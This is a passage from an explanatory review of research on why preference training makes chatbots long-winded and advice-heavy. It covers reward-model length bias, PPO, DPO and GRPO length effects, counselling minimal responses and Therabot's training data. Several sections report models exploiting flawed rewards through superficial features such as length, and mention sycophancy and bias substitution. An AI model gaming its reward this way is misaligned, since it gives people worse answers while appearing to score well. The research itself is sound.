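Both corrections estimate a single effect of length for all prompts, which Fein and colleagues show can be a problem. They tested a different method, by Huang and colleagues, that also adjusts reward scores for length globally. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But reward scores are used to choose between replies to the same prompt, and among those replies the average size of the correlation was 0.12, no better than the 0.10 before the correction.

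Such controls are now routine. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, so they extended the method to sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's rival ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. These adjustments change the published rankings but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes still has to deal with the bias separately.

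### When the longer answer deserves to win

A preference for longer answers is sometimes justified. Zhao and colleagues note that thorough explanations usually take more words and that users sometimes ask for detail. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then give the answer too little credit.

Corrections for length bias can do damage if they ignore good reasons for preferring a longer reply. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in experiments by Bu and colleagues, two standard ways of removing this bias from reward models both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adaptive correction meant to preserve the legitimate influence of length.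 *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) trains the reward model on pairs of replies with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar length but different content, so that it can learn to distinguish content from length. People sometimes prefer the shorter or less heavily formatted reply, and *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of Arena votes where they did.

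One can usually tell whether extra words add anything to a factual answer, but this is harder to judge for the replies to the student who failed a test. GPT-4o's 260-word reply contains six suggestions that GPT-4.5's 50-word reply does not, so a rater who prefers the longer reply may be responding to the suggestions rather than showing length bias. None of these audits varied the amount of advice while holding length and warmth fixed, so they provide evidence about length and layout but very little about why chatbots offer solutions.

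Many automated judges grade replies against a rubric, a checklist of things a good reply should do or avoid, and this may favour advice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that a reply meets by including something. Among replies to the same prompt, longer ones met more of those criteria but did no better on criteria about leaving things out. A reply that offers sympathy and asks one question would meet few of the criteria on such a rubric, and LLM judges sometimes give low marks to brief counselling turns.

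Developers can't predict how a finished chatbot will write from even a thorough audit of its reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a Llama 3 chatbot with DPO, using the reward model that had almost no bias toward lists and three biased ones. For each prompt, the chatbot learned from the replies that the reward model scored best and worst out of five. With all four reward models, training made the chatbot use lists and bold type more often. Perhaps the replies with better content also tended to contain lists, so the chatbot learned both together.

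## Training experiments that make answers longer or shorter

Researchers can test more directly what makes a chatbot long-winded by changing one part of its training and seeing whether the replies change. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go* with Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. Other researchers had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, but had largely dismissed this as a quirk of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of RLHF's apparent success came just from longer answers.

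The researchers used three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons in which human raters chose between long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies written by a language model. The model wrote the losing replies under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so no person chose between them. For each set, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to train the assistant model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time.

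| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average reply before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average reply after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that came with length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| The same share, with a stronger penalty for change | 85% | 44% | 81% |

To calculate the shares, the researchers grouped replies by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each bin. A gain within a bin cannot come from length, so they attributed the rest of the gain to replies getting longer.

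The 98% for WebGPT is unreliable because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bins held replies from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the training with triple the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. This kept the lengths closer together and gave 85%, which is probably the better figure. The 85% is still only the share associated with length, and length may not have caused all of it, because a longer answer usually contains more information.

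Two of the paper's sample answers show what the extra length can contain. One user asks, out of curiosity, why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote a long paragraph that digressed into medical conditions and suggested that "medications and/or lifestyle changes could help", so part of the added text was advice the user hadn't asked for. The other question is which mixture a magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options at length.

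### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw away the learned reward model and scored replies on their length and nothing else:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

The score is highest, at 1, when the reply y has exactly the target length L, and it falls as the reply gets longer or shorter than that. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, all based on OpenAI models, compared the resulting replies with those of the model before PPO. The table shows how often the panel preferred the new reply.

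| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No PPO, longest of eight replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on thousands of preferences. The WebGPT results don't fit the explanation that the judges simply like long answers. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from the model with the learned reward, and it also beat the longest-of-eight method, whose answers averaged 141 tokens.

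The researchers suspect that the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model kept the longer replies from filling up with repetition. Repetitive filler is very unlikely under the fine-tuned model, so it incurs a large penalty, and the model can write more with the least penalty by adding description. When the researchers removed the penalty, replies on RLCD grew from 98 tokens to 163 but the win rate fell from 64% to 51%, which supports this idea.

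In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues also directly compared PPO that rewarded only length with PPO that used the learned reward. The length-only model won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and RLCD but only 43% on Stack, so on technical questions the other model had picked up something beyond length from the learned reward.

### Countermeasures that worked and failed

The researchers next tried to stop the answers from getting longer. The table gives the average length in tokens and, in brackets, how often the panel preferred the answers to those from standard PPO.

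| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rescale the rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Stronger penalty for change | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Subtract points for length | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Leave long replies out of PPO | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |
| Balance the preference data | not run | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
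| Add mismatched pairs to the data | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. None of the changes to PPO brought the replies back to their original length, and all of them led to lower reward.

Changing the data worked better, at least on Stack. The researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer replies were preferred as often as shorter ones at every difference in length. Answers on Stack then averaged 148 tokens after PPO, down from 203 before it, and the panel preferred them to the standard ones. This is the clearest causal result in the paper, because only the selection of preference pairs changed while the model and algorithm stayed the same.

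The same balancing helped little on the other two datasets, WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model matched raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the researchers didn't use it for PPO. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still strongly favored long replies after balancing.

Whether training lengthens replies also depends on the kind of preference used. When the researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, it gave longer replies slightly lower scores, and PPO did not lengthen the replies. They point out that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

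In later experiments, RLHF lengthened answers in some cases but not others. Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, another open model, on the WebGPT data, and its answers grew from 198 tokens to 261. They also mention preliminary experiments in which other combinations of model and data didn't lengthen answers. Kim and colleagues ran PPO on OpenLLaMA-3B with a reward model that clearly favoured long replies, yet the average length barely changed, from 2,061 to 2,048 (apparently in characters).

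### How training amplifies a small preference

In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet reinforcement learning with PPO more than doubled the length of the model's answers. Several steps of training can each strengthen a slight preference for longer answers.

Amplification starts in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked their reward models' confidence on each training pair. Confidence stayed low for most pairs, and the pairs where it became high were mostly ones in which the rater had preferred the longer reply. The models' confident mistakes were overwhelmingly pairs in which they scored the longer reply higher but the rater preferred the shorter one. The models learned length easily but apparently had difficulty learning the qualities that decided most comparisons. Among eight replies to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between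 length and reward averaged 0.72.

Reinforcement learning then turns differences in score into differences in behaviour. If training ran to its ideal end point, the probability of each reply would be

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies a reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

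Take the earlier invented example, in which the long answer scores 0.3 points more than the short one and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater would prefer it 57% of the time. Suppose that these are the only two possible answers and that the model starts out equally likely to write either. The odds of the long answer become exp(0.3/β) to 1:

| β | How often the trained model writes the long answer |
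|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

With β at 1, the model writes long answers as often as raters prefer them. With β at 0.1, it writes them nearly every time, even if raters preferred them only slightly more than half the time. Real training stops short of this ideal end point, and the scale of the scores matters as much as β, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. But maximising a score generally turns a slight preference among raters into something the model does nearly always.

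A real model can also write replies longer than any the raters compared. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes a common pattern in which strong optimisation moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. How much this lengthens replies depends on the reward model. The one that Zhao and colleagues studied showed no clear trend above 200 tokens, so it would do little to push replies beyond that length.

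### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model that could pick up a length bias, but it can produce the same result. It treats the assistant model's own probabilities as a score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the model before DPO, so a reply scores highly if training has made it more likely. DPO minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the same penalty that developers use to train ordinary reward models.

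In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. In Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue, chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any example there. They were longest with small values of β, as the calculation above suggests.

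Part of the explanation may be how DPO scores replies. A reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer reply's score has more terms. If training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, and β were 1, a 200-token reply would score 2 and a 100-token reply would score 1. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that this dependence on length is specific to DPO, because an ordinary reward model produces one number for the whole reply. The paper's fix, SamPO, counts the same number of tokens from each reply and reduced verbosity in three models.

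Repeating DPO can make replies longer with each round. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a method in which a model already trained with DPO scores new replies and is then trained on the resulting preferences. Without a correction for length, the preferred replies were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, a far larger gap than in a good preference dataset, so the next round would make replies even longer.

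*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls length bias "particularly pronounced" in DPO. But in the one direct comparison here, Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO, and it lengthened replies less than PPO did on all three of their datasets. Replies reached 164 tokens with DPO and 230 with PPO on WebGPT, 248 and 257 on Stack, and 68 and 94 on RLCD. Settings such as β could easily change that ranking.

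Park and colleagues' repair adds one term inside the sigmoid:

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + α(|chosen| − |rejected|))

The bars stand for length in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen reply is longer than the rejected one, the added term already explains part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less. Both scores are zero at the start of DPO, so without the correction every pair has a weight of 0.5 in the first update. With α at 0.01, the weight drops to 0.38 if the chosen reply is 50 tokens longer and rises to 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

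With this correction, answers stayed much closer to their length before DPO. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers had similar average lengths, the corrected models did better than the uncorrected ones by close to 20 percentage points on dialogue and 15 on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without the correction, keeping answers short required a high β, which also limits every other improvement.

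### The length effect in GRPO

Reasoning models may also give long answers for a reason that doesn't involve a preference for them. Many developers train these models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, which learned to reason without supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that R1-Zero's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, and that the model began to reconsider what it had written. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the added length to a division in GRPO's formula, though many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to think harder.

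For each question, the model writes G answers. Each answer receives a reward R_i, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts this into an advantage, which measures how the answer did relative to the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training then raises the following quantity, simplified from *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) by leaving out a cap on the size of each update.

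J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t ρ_i,t A_i

The inner sum runs over the tokens t of answer y_i, which has |y_i| tokens. The ratio ρ_i,t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Raising J makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely.

The division by |y_i| is where length comes in. Suppose the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Leaving aside the factor 1/G, which is the same for all four, each token gets this weight:

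| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

When one answer is ten times as long as another, training adjusts the probability of each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. Training therefore favours long answers among wrong ones, because it penalises each token less, and short answers among right ones, because it rewards each token more.

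The overall effect depends on how often the model is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that hard training questions produce more wrong answers, and so more pressure towards longer answers, until the model can solve most of them. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), right and wrong answers generally balance out within a GRPO update, which keeps the effect modest, though it is stronger in a related algorithm called GSPO. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a simpler training method with the same kind of weighting produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones, as the arithmetic predicts.

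Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using competition mathematics problems. Responses grew under both algorithms while the model was improving, so the two divisions don't explain all the growth, and some of the added length probably reflects useful reasoning. Once improvement slowed, GRPO kept making responses longer and Dr. GRPO largely didn't. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

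The same flaw may also affect ordinary RLHF. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. One of them was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues had used. If Singhal's version had the flaw, it might have contributed to the results, but it can't have been the main cause, because the same set-up shortened answers after Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data.

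It is unclear whether any of this lengthens the answer a user sees. In the R1-Zero format, the model writes its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and |y_i| covers both. Liu and colleagues' reward checked only whether the final answer was correct, so a long explanation after it earned nothing. The weaker penalty applies to every token of a long wrong response, including the visible ones, so it may also lengthen the visible answer. But the reported growth is in the response as a whole, and all of it could be in the reasoning.

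A message about failing a test has no correct answer for a program to check, but developers can use GRPO with a reward model instead. A "wrong" answer is then one that scores below the average for its group. Dividing by length would soften the penalty on long, poorly rated replies, but which kinds of replies the reward model scores highly would probably matter more.

### Rewards that separate length from content

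Balancing the data, as Singhal and colleagues did, throws away many pairs and leaves the rest as confusing as before. Kim and colleagues instead had GPT-4o mini write matched pairs that differ in either length or content. The model rewrote replies from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred reply was clearly longer. When it kept the length the same, it made the content worse, for example by removing details.

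They then checked whether changing the length alone reversed a model's choice between the two original replies. In 47% of pairs, it did so more than half the time. For these pairs, they matched the favoured reply to the length of the other reply and trained the reward model to prefer the other reply. They also trained it to prefer original replies over degraded ones of the same length. This came to about 412,000 training pairs.

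After PPO, they compared each version of OpenLLaMA-3B with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval:

| Training | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2,061 | 26% | 17% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 2,048 | 28% | 19% |
| PPO, ODIN (an earlier correction) | 1,026 | 11% | 12% |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 1,118 | 33% | 37% |

Replies became 45% shorter than with the ordinary reward model and won more often, even without an adjustment for length. It's hard to say what improved their quality. On a general benchmark of reward models, the retrained model chose the better of two replies 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. On Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter reply, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so it no longer favored longer replies but still did no better than chance. The corrected labels also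 came from a model's reversals rather than from people who had read the rewritten replies.

The adaptive correction by Bu and colleagues splits the reward model's score into parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

Here q is a score for quality, l is a score for length, and w is a weight that the model computes from the message x. The weight could be high for a request for a full explanation and low for a narrow factual question. During training, a further penalty keeps q from tracking length.

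On WebGPT, with Vicuna-7B, the adaptive method cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to about zero and slightly improved agreement with raters, from 62.2% to 63.2%. Balancing the data had lowered agreement to 59.1%. After PPO, answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward model and 125 for balanced data. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive model's answers in 37% of comparisons with the ordinary model, preferred the ordinary model's in 28%, and called the rest ties. It preferred the ordinary model's answers to the balanced model's by 45% to 25%. GPT-4o may favour long answers, which would help explain why the shortest ones did so badly, but not why the adaptive model beat a wordier one.

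An adaptive weight could help in emotional conversations by letting the same chatbot write at length about tax and briefly about grief. However, the weight is learned from raters' choices, so if raters reward long replies to sad messages, the reward model will learn to favor them too.

### What replaces length when training penalises it

A model that can no longer earn reward by writing more may find another way to earn it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their trivia experiment, in which a length penalty made a model overconfident, is the main demonstration. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and one of the newer Skywork reward models, and changed the reward to

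r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times for each value of λ. With λ at 8, every hundred tokens cost 8 points.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

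The model lost 15 percentage points of accuracy on trivia, a large drop for replies only 34 tokens (17%) shorter. The proposed mechanism is plausible, because hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens and the reward models tested earlier gave lower scores to answers that contained them. A length penalty would discourage hedges further. It is less clear why the model also answered fewer questions correctly. The unchanged multiple-choice scores suggest that the training didn't remove the knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show which change in the replies produced the errors.

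Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed for a reward model on a fixed collection of replies can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The outcome also depends on which model developers train with the reward and what that model tends to write. The researchers therefore recommend training a model, or at least selecting its highest-scoring replies, and then measuring several traits at once, including confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published papers they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution.

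The researchers also examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other users had judged them to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, controlling for the model and the prompt. Agreeing with someone takes fewer words than explaining tactfully why they were wrong, so a penalty on length could in principle push a chatbot towards agreement. However, the models trained in the trivia experiment showed no significant change on tests of sycophancy.

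### Small open models and commercial chatbots

Most of the models trained in these experiments were small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the researchers used public preference data and LLM judges. Singhal and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger closed models, whose developers have better data and more elaborate training. In their tests, a larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate, but even that model is tiny by commercial standards.

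The mechanisms in these experiments should apply to commercial chatbots more reliably than the numbers do. If a commercial reward model favours long replies, strong optimisation will exaggerate that preference, because the arithmetic is the same for models of any size. Whether commercial reward models still favour length is unknown. A doubling of reply length in Llama-7B is therefore good evidence that preference training can make a chatbot long-winded, but it isn't a reliable guide to how much the training lengthened any particular commercial chatbot's replies.

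Singhal and colleagues counted tokens but didn't count suggestions, so their results don't measure the advice in the answer about rolling out of bed. Their methods could easily be adapted to do so. One could sort preference pairs by whether the chosen reply gives more advice than the rejected one, balance them as the researchers balanced Stack for length, and count the suggestions that a model trained on them makes to people who only describe a feeling. If the model made fewer suggestions while its replies stayed about the same length, raters' preferences would be a cause of the advice as well as the length.

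## Example conversations in the training data

During supervised fine-tuning, a model has little chance to learn to answer a sad message with "that sounds hard" if none of the example replies does so.

Counselling dialogues are a good place to check this because counsellors sometimes deliberately give very short replies, known as minimal responses, to let the client keep talking. In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) counted these responses in seven collections of counselling dialogues and then tested whether models would produce them.

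### Brief turns in human and synthetic dialogues

Language models wrote four of the collections, and the other three came from people. AnnoMI contains transcripts of face-to-face counselling videos, PsyDial-D4 contains online text counselling with the clients' messages rewritten for anonymity, and KokoroChat contains typed role-plays by trained counsellors.

Qi looked for minimal responses in two steps. The first kept counsellor turns of at most 10 words in English, or 15 characters in Chinese and Japanese, if the client's next message had at least 5 words or 10 characters. A reply of that length is a rough sign that the client kept talking. The second step used keyword lists to remove short questions, suggestions, thanks, greetings and similar turns.

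In the second step, GPT-5.4-mini used the surrounding messages to sort each remaining turn into one of three groups: a bare acknowledgement such as "mm-hm", a brief piece of empathy or reflection, or something else. "Okay" would count as an acknowledgement if the client was telling a story, but not if the counsellor was agreeing to an appointment time. Qi checked 100 turns from each group in each human collection by hand and agreed with more than 94% of the labels in every group.

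| Collection | Language | Counsellor's turns written by | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | English | Model | 491,304 | 3 | under 0.01% |
| SmileChat | Chinese | Model | 309,698 | 69 | 0.02% |
| PsyDTCorpus | Chinese | Model | 86,054 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| CPsyCounD | Chinese | Model | 24,220 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| PsyDial-D4 | Chinese | People | 90,031 | 3,639 | 4.0% |
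| KokoroChat | Japanese | People | 237,735 | 11,302 | 4.8% |
| AnnoMI | English | People | 4,859 | 1,005 | 20.7% |

The synthetic collections contain 74 minimal responses in about 911,000 counsellor turns, or roughly one in 12,000. AnnoMI's share is probably so high because people say "mm-hm" far more often than they type it, so the 4% to 5% in the two text collections is a better guide for chatbots. The filter may also have missed some minimal responses, such as those followed by only a few words from the client.

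Qi noticed that the synthetic counsellors' longer turns often expressed sympathy and then asked a question, so they were not necessarily advice. In PsyDTCorpus, 67.4% of counsellor turns end with a question mark, compared with 43.9% in CPsyCounD. A model trained on these dialogues could learn to always say something without learning to offer solutions.

### What models trained on each kind of dialogue wrote

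For the second part of the study, Qi picked points in the human dialogues where the counsellor had given a minimal response. Two language models checked that each point was suitable, which left 284 test cases in Chinese, 300 in Japanese and 299 in English. Each tested model was given the conversation so far and wrote the counsellor's next turn. General-purpose models did this twice, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to prefer a minimal response while the client is still expressing feelings or describing experiences. The lengths below appear to be in characters.

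| Test | Model | Average length | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3-8B | 76 | 0% |
| Chinese | Qwen3-8B, told to be brief | 24 | 24% |
| Chinese | GPT-5.4 | 132 | 0% |
| Chinese | GPT-5.4, told to be brief | 9 | 97% |
| Chinese | SoulChat2.0 (synthetic dialogues) | 52 | 0% |
| Chinese | MindChat (synthetic dialogues) | 58 | 0.4% |
| Chinese | PsyDial-Pi4 (human dialogues) | 47 | 13% |
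| Chinese | Human counsellors | 5 | 100% |
| Japanese | Llama-3.1-Swallow | 41 | 3% |
| Japanese | Llama-3.1-Swallow, told to be brief | 20 | 35% |
| Japanese | GPT-5.4 | 66 | 0% |
| Japanese | GPT-5.4, told to be brief | 10 | 82% |
| Japanese | KokoroChat-Full (human dialogues) | 13 | 83% |
| Japanese | Human counsellors | 4 | 100% |

In English, Qi tested only Llama-3, which went from 0% to 95% when given the instruction. The test may have been easy, since the transcripts mark unfinished sentences with a hyphen.

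The most informative comparison is between two of the Japanese models, Llama-3.1-Swallow and KokoroChat-Full, which is the same model fine-tuned on the KokoroChat dialogues. Qi repeated the fine-tuning without the dialogues that had supplied test cases, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The share of minimal responses rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 83% after. This is close to a before-and-after experiment, although the two models may not have received identical prompts.

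PsyDial-Pi4 was also trained on human dialogues but reached only 13%. Minimal responses made up 4.0% of its training collection, close to KokoroChat's 4.8%, so their share alone can't explain the gap. The two models also differ in language, starting model, training method and number of training dialogues (1,898 and 5,592). Two-thirds of KokoroChat's brief turns are bare acknowledgements, while three-quarters of PsyDial-D4's are short expressions of empathy or reflection, which may be harder to learn. Human examples can evidently teach a model to give very brief replies, but not reliably.

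SoulChat2.0 and MindChat probably did not give minimal responses even before they were trained on synthetic dialogues, and that training did not add the habit. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4, which are not counselling models, produced no minimal responses either.

A bigger problem with the test is that a minimal response was the right answer every time, so a program that could only write "mm-hm" would score 100%. The results therefore show whether a model will give a minimal response, but not whether it can tell when one is appropriate. More than 95% of counsellor turns in KokoroChat are not minimal responses, and Qi did not test what KokoroChat-Full writes at those points. Qi acknowledges that repeating "Hmm" could irritate a client, and that a brief turn did not necessarily help just because a human counsellor chose it.

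GPT-5.4's jump from 0% to 97% in Chinese shows that it could already write these turns. Its training left it with a different default, but the test can't show whether that default came from the example replies, the raters' preferences or something else.

### How judges scored the counsellors' own words

Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, also graded every reply for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. GPT-5.4's long replies averaged 2.23 out of a possible 2.25 in Chinese and 2.12 in Japanese, while the human counsellors averaged 0.46 and 0.52. When GPT-5.4 followed the instruction to be brief, its averages fell to 0.41 and 0.63.

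The same judges separately rated how likely each reply was to interrupt the client, from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4's long replies scored 3.62 and 2.81, compared with 0.12 and 0.01 for the counsellors' turns. So the judges could recognise that a long reply would cut the client off, but the quality rubric didn't reward avoiding this. The judges also graded all the replies to a test case side by side, which may have made the short ones look especially thin.

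Developers often use LLM judges to decide which example conversations to keep in training data. If they applied this rubric to real counselling transcripts, they would throw out many of the counsellors' best-timed turns and keep the long speeches.

### Therabot's three sets of conversations

Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Unusually, its developers have described what happened each time they changed the example conversations. Nicholas Jacobson, the project's senior researcher, gave the fullest accounts in two interviews, Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025) and Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025).

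The team began in 2019 with hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums, because studies of cancer survivors had linked such forums to better mental health. The model learned to write like a person posting on the forum instead of someone answering the post. When the team sent its usual test message, "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?", the model's reply, as Jacobson paraphrases it, described feeling depressed every day, struggling to get out of bed and wanting life to be over.

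They then switched to transcripts of thousands of psychotherapy training videos. The new model answered the same message with "Mm-hm", then "go on", and within about five turns it was attributing the user's problems to their mother. The team judged about one reply in ten acceptable.

After that they wrote the conversations themselves. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project. They worked chapter by chapter through the manuals of treatments that had succeeded in clinical trials, picked out techniques that suited a text chat, invented a patient and wrote both sides of the dialogue. A second team member reviewed each dialogue before it went into the training data. By mid-2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, the team judged about nine in ten replies to be what they wanted.

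None of this was a controlled experiment. The team graded its own model, Jacobson was describing the replies from memory, and the underlying model may have changed along with the data. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the same two failures but attributes the account to the Dartmouth researchers. Still, each model's replies resembled its training conversations so closely that those conversations are by far the most likely explanation.

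Accounts of the later versions differ slightly. Michael Heinz, another of the developers, told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. But *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of such systems, reports that the team fine-tuned two existing open models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, on expert-curated dialogues. Jacobson also described the method to Crisis Now as "expert supervised fine-tuning", and contrasted it with prompting, which might only work on the surface. In Qi's Japanese test, though, GPT-5.4 with a prompt produced minimal responses about as often as the fine-tuned KokoroChat-Full.

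"Mm-hm" was a failure for Therabot but a success in Qi's test. Jacobson's explanation is that "mm-hm" works in a room, where the therapist is also nodding along, but not in a chat window. That can't fully explain the difference, because counsellors in both of Qi's text collections did type such turns, though not often. The message being answered also matters. "What should I do?" is a request for advice, whereas Qi's clients were mostly in the middle of telling the counsellor something.

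Therabot still gave advice readily, even though experts wrote its training conversations. Jacobson says that users found it "completely unacceptable" when the chatbot asked many questions about them and offered nothing in return. Partly for that reason, people with clinical training deliberately chose a solution-oriented style, in which Therabot focused on the user's problem early and offered something the user could act on.

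### Example replies for general assistants

Much less is public about the examples behind general-purpose chatbots. In their InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues published some of the instructions that OpenAI gave contractors for evaluating replies. The written instructions discouraged overly long or rambling answers. They also described a helpful reply as one that helps users solve their task. That standard suits most messages, but it could lead contractors to treat a user's bad day as a task to solve.

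Developers sometimes want training examples to teach a format. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, says that fine-tuning should teach the model to answer questions, summarise documents and "provide a list when asked for a recipe". This becomes a problem if the model also gives a list when someone describes a personal difficulty. Lucie's developers released one version fine-tuned on human data and another on a mixture of templated data and instructions produced by ChatGPT. Sending both versions the same emotional messages would be a simple way to look for a style inherited from ChatGPT, although the two training sets differ in more than who wrote them.

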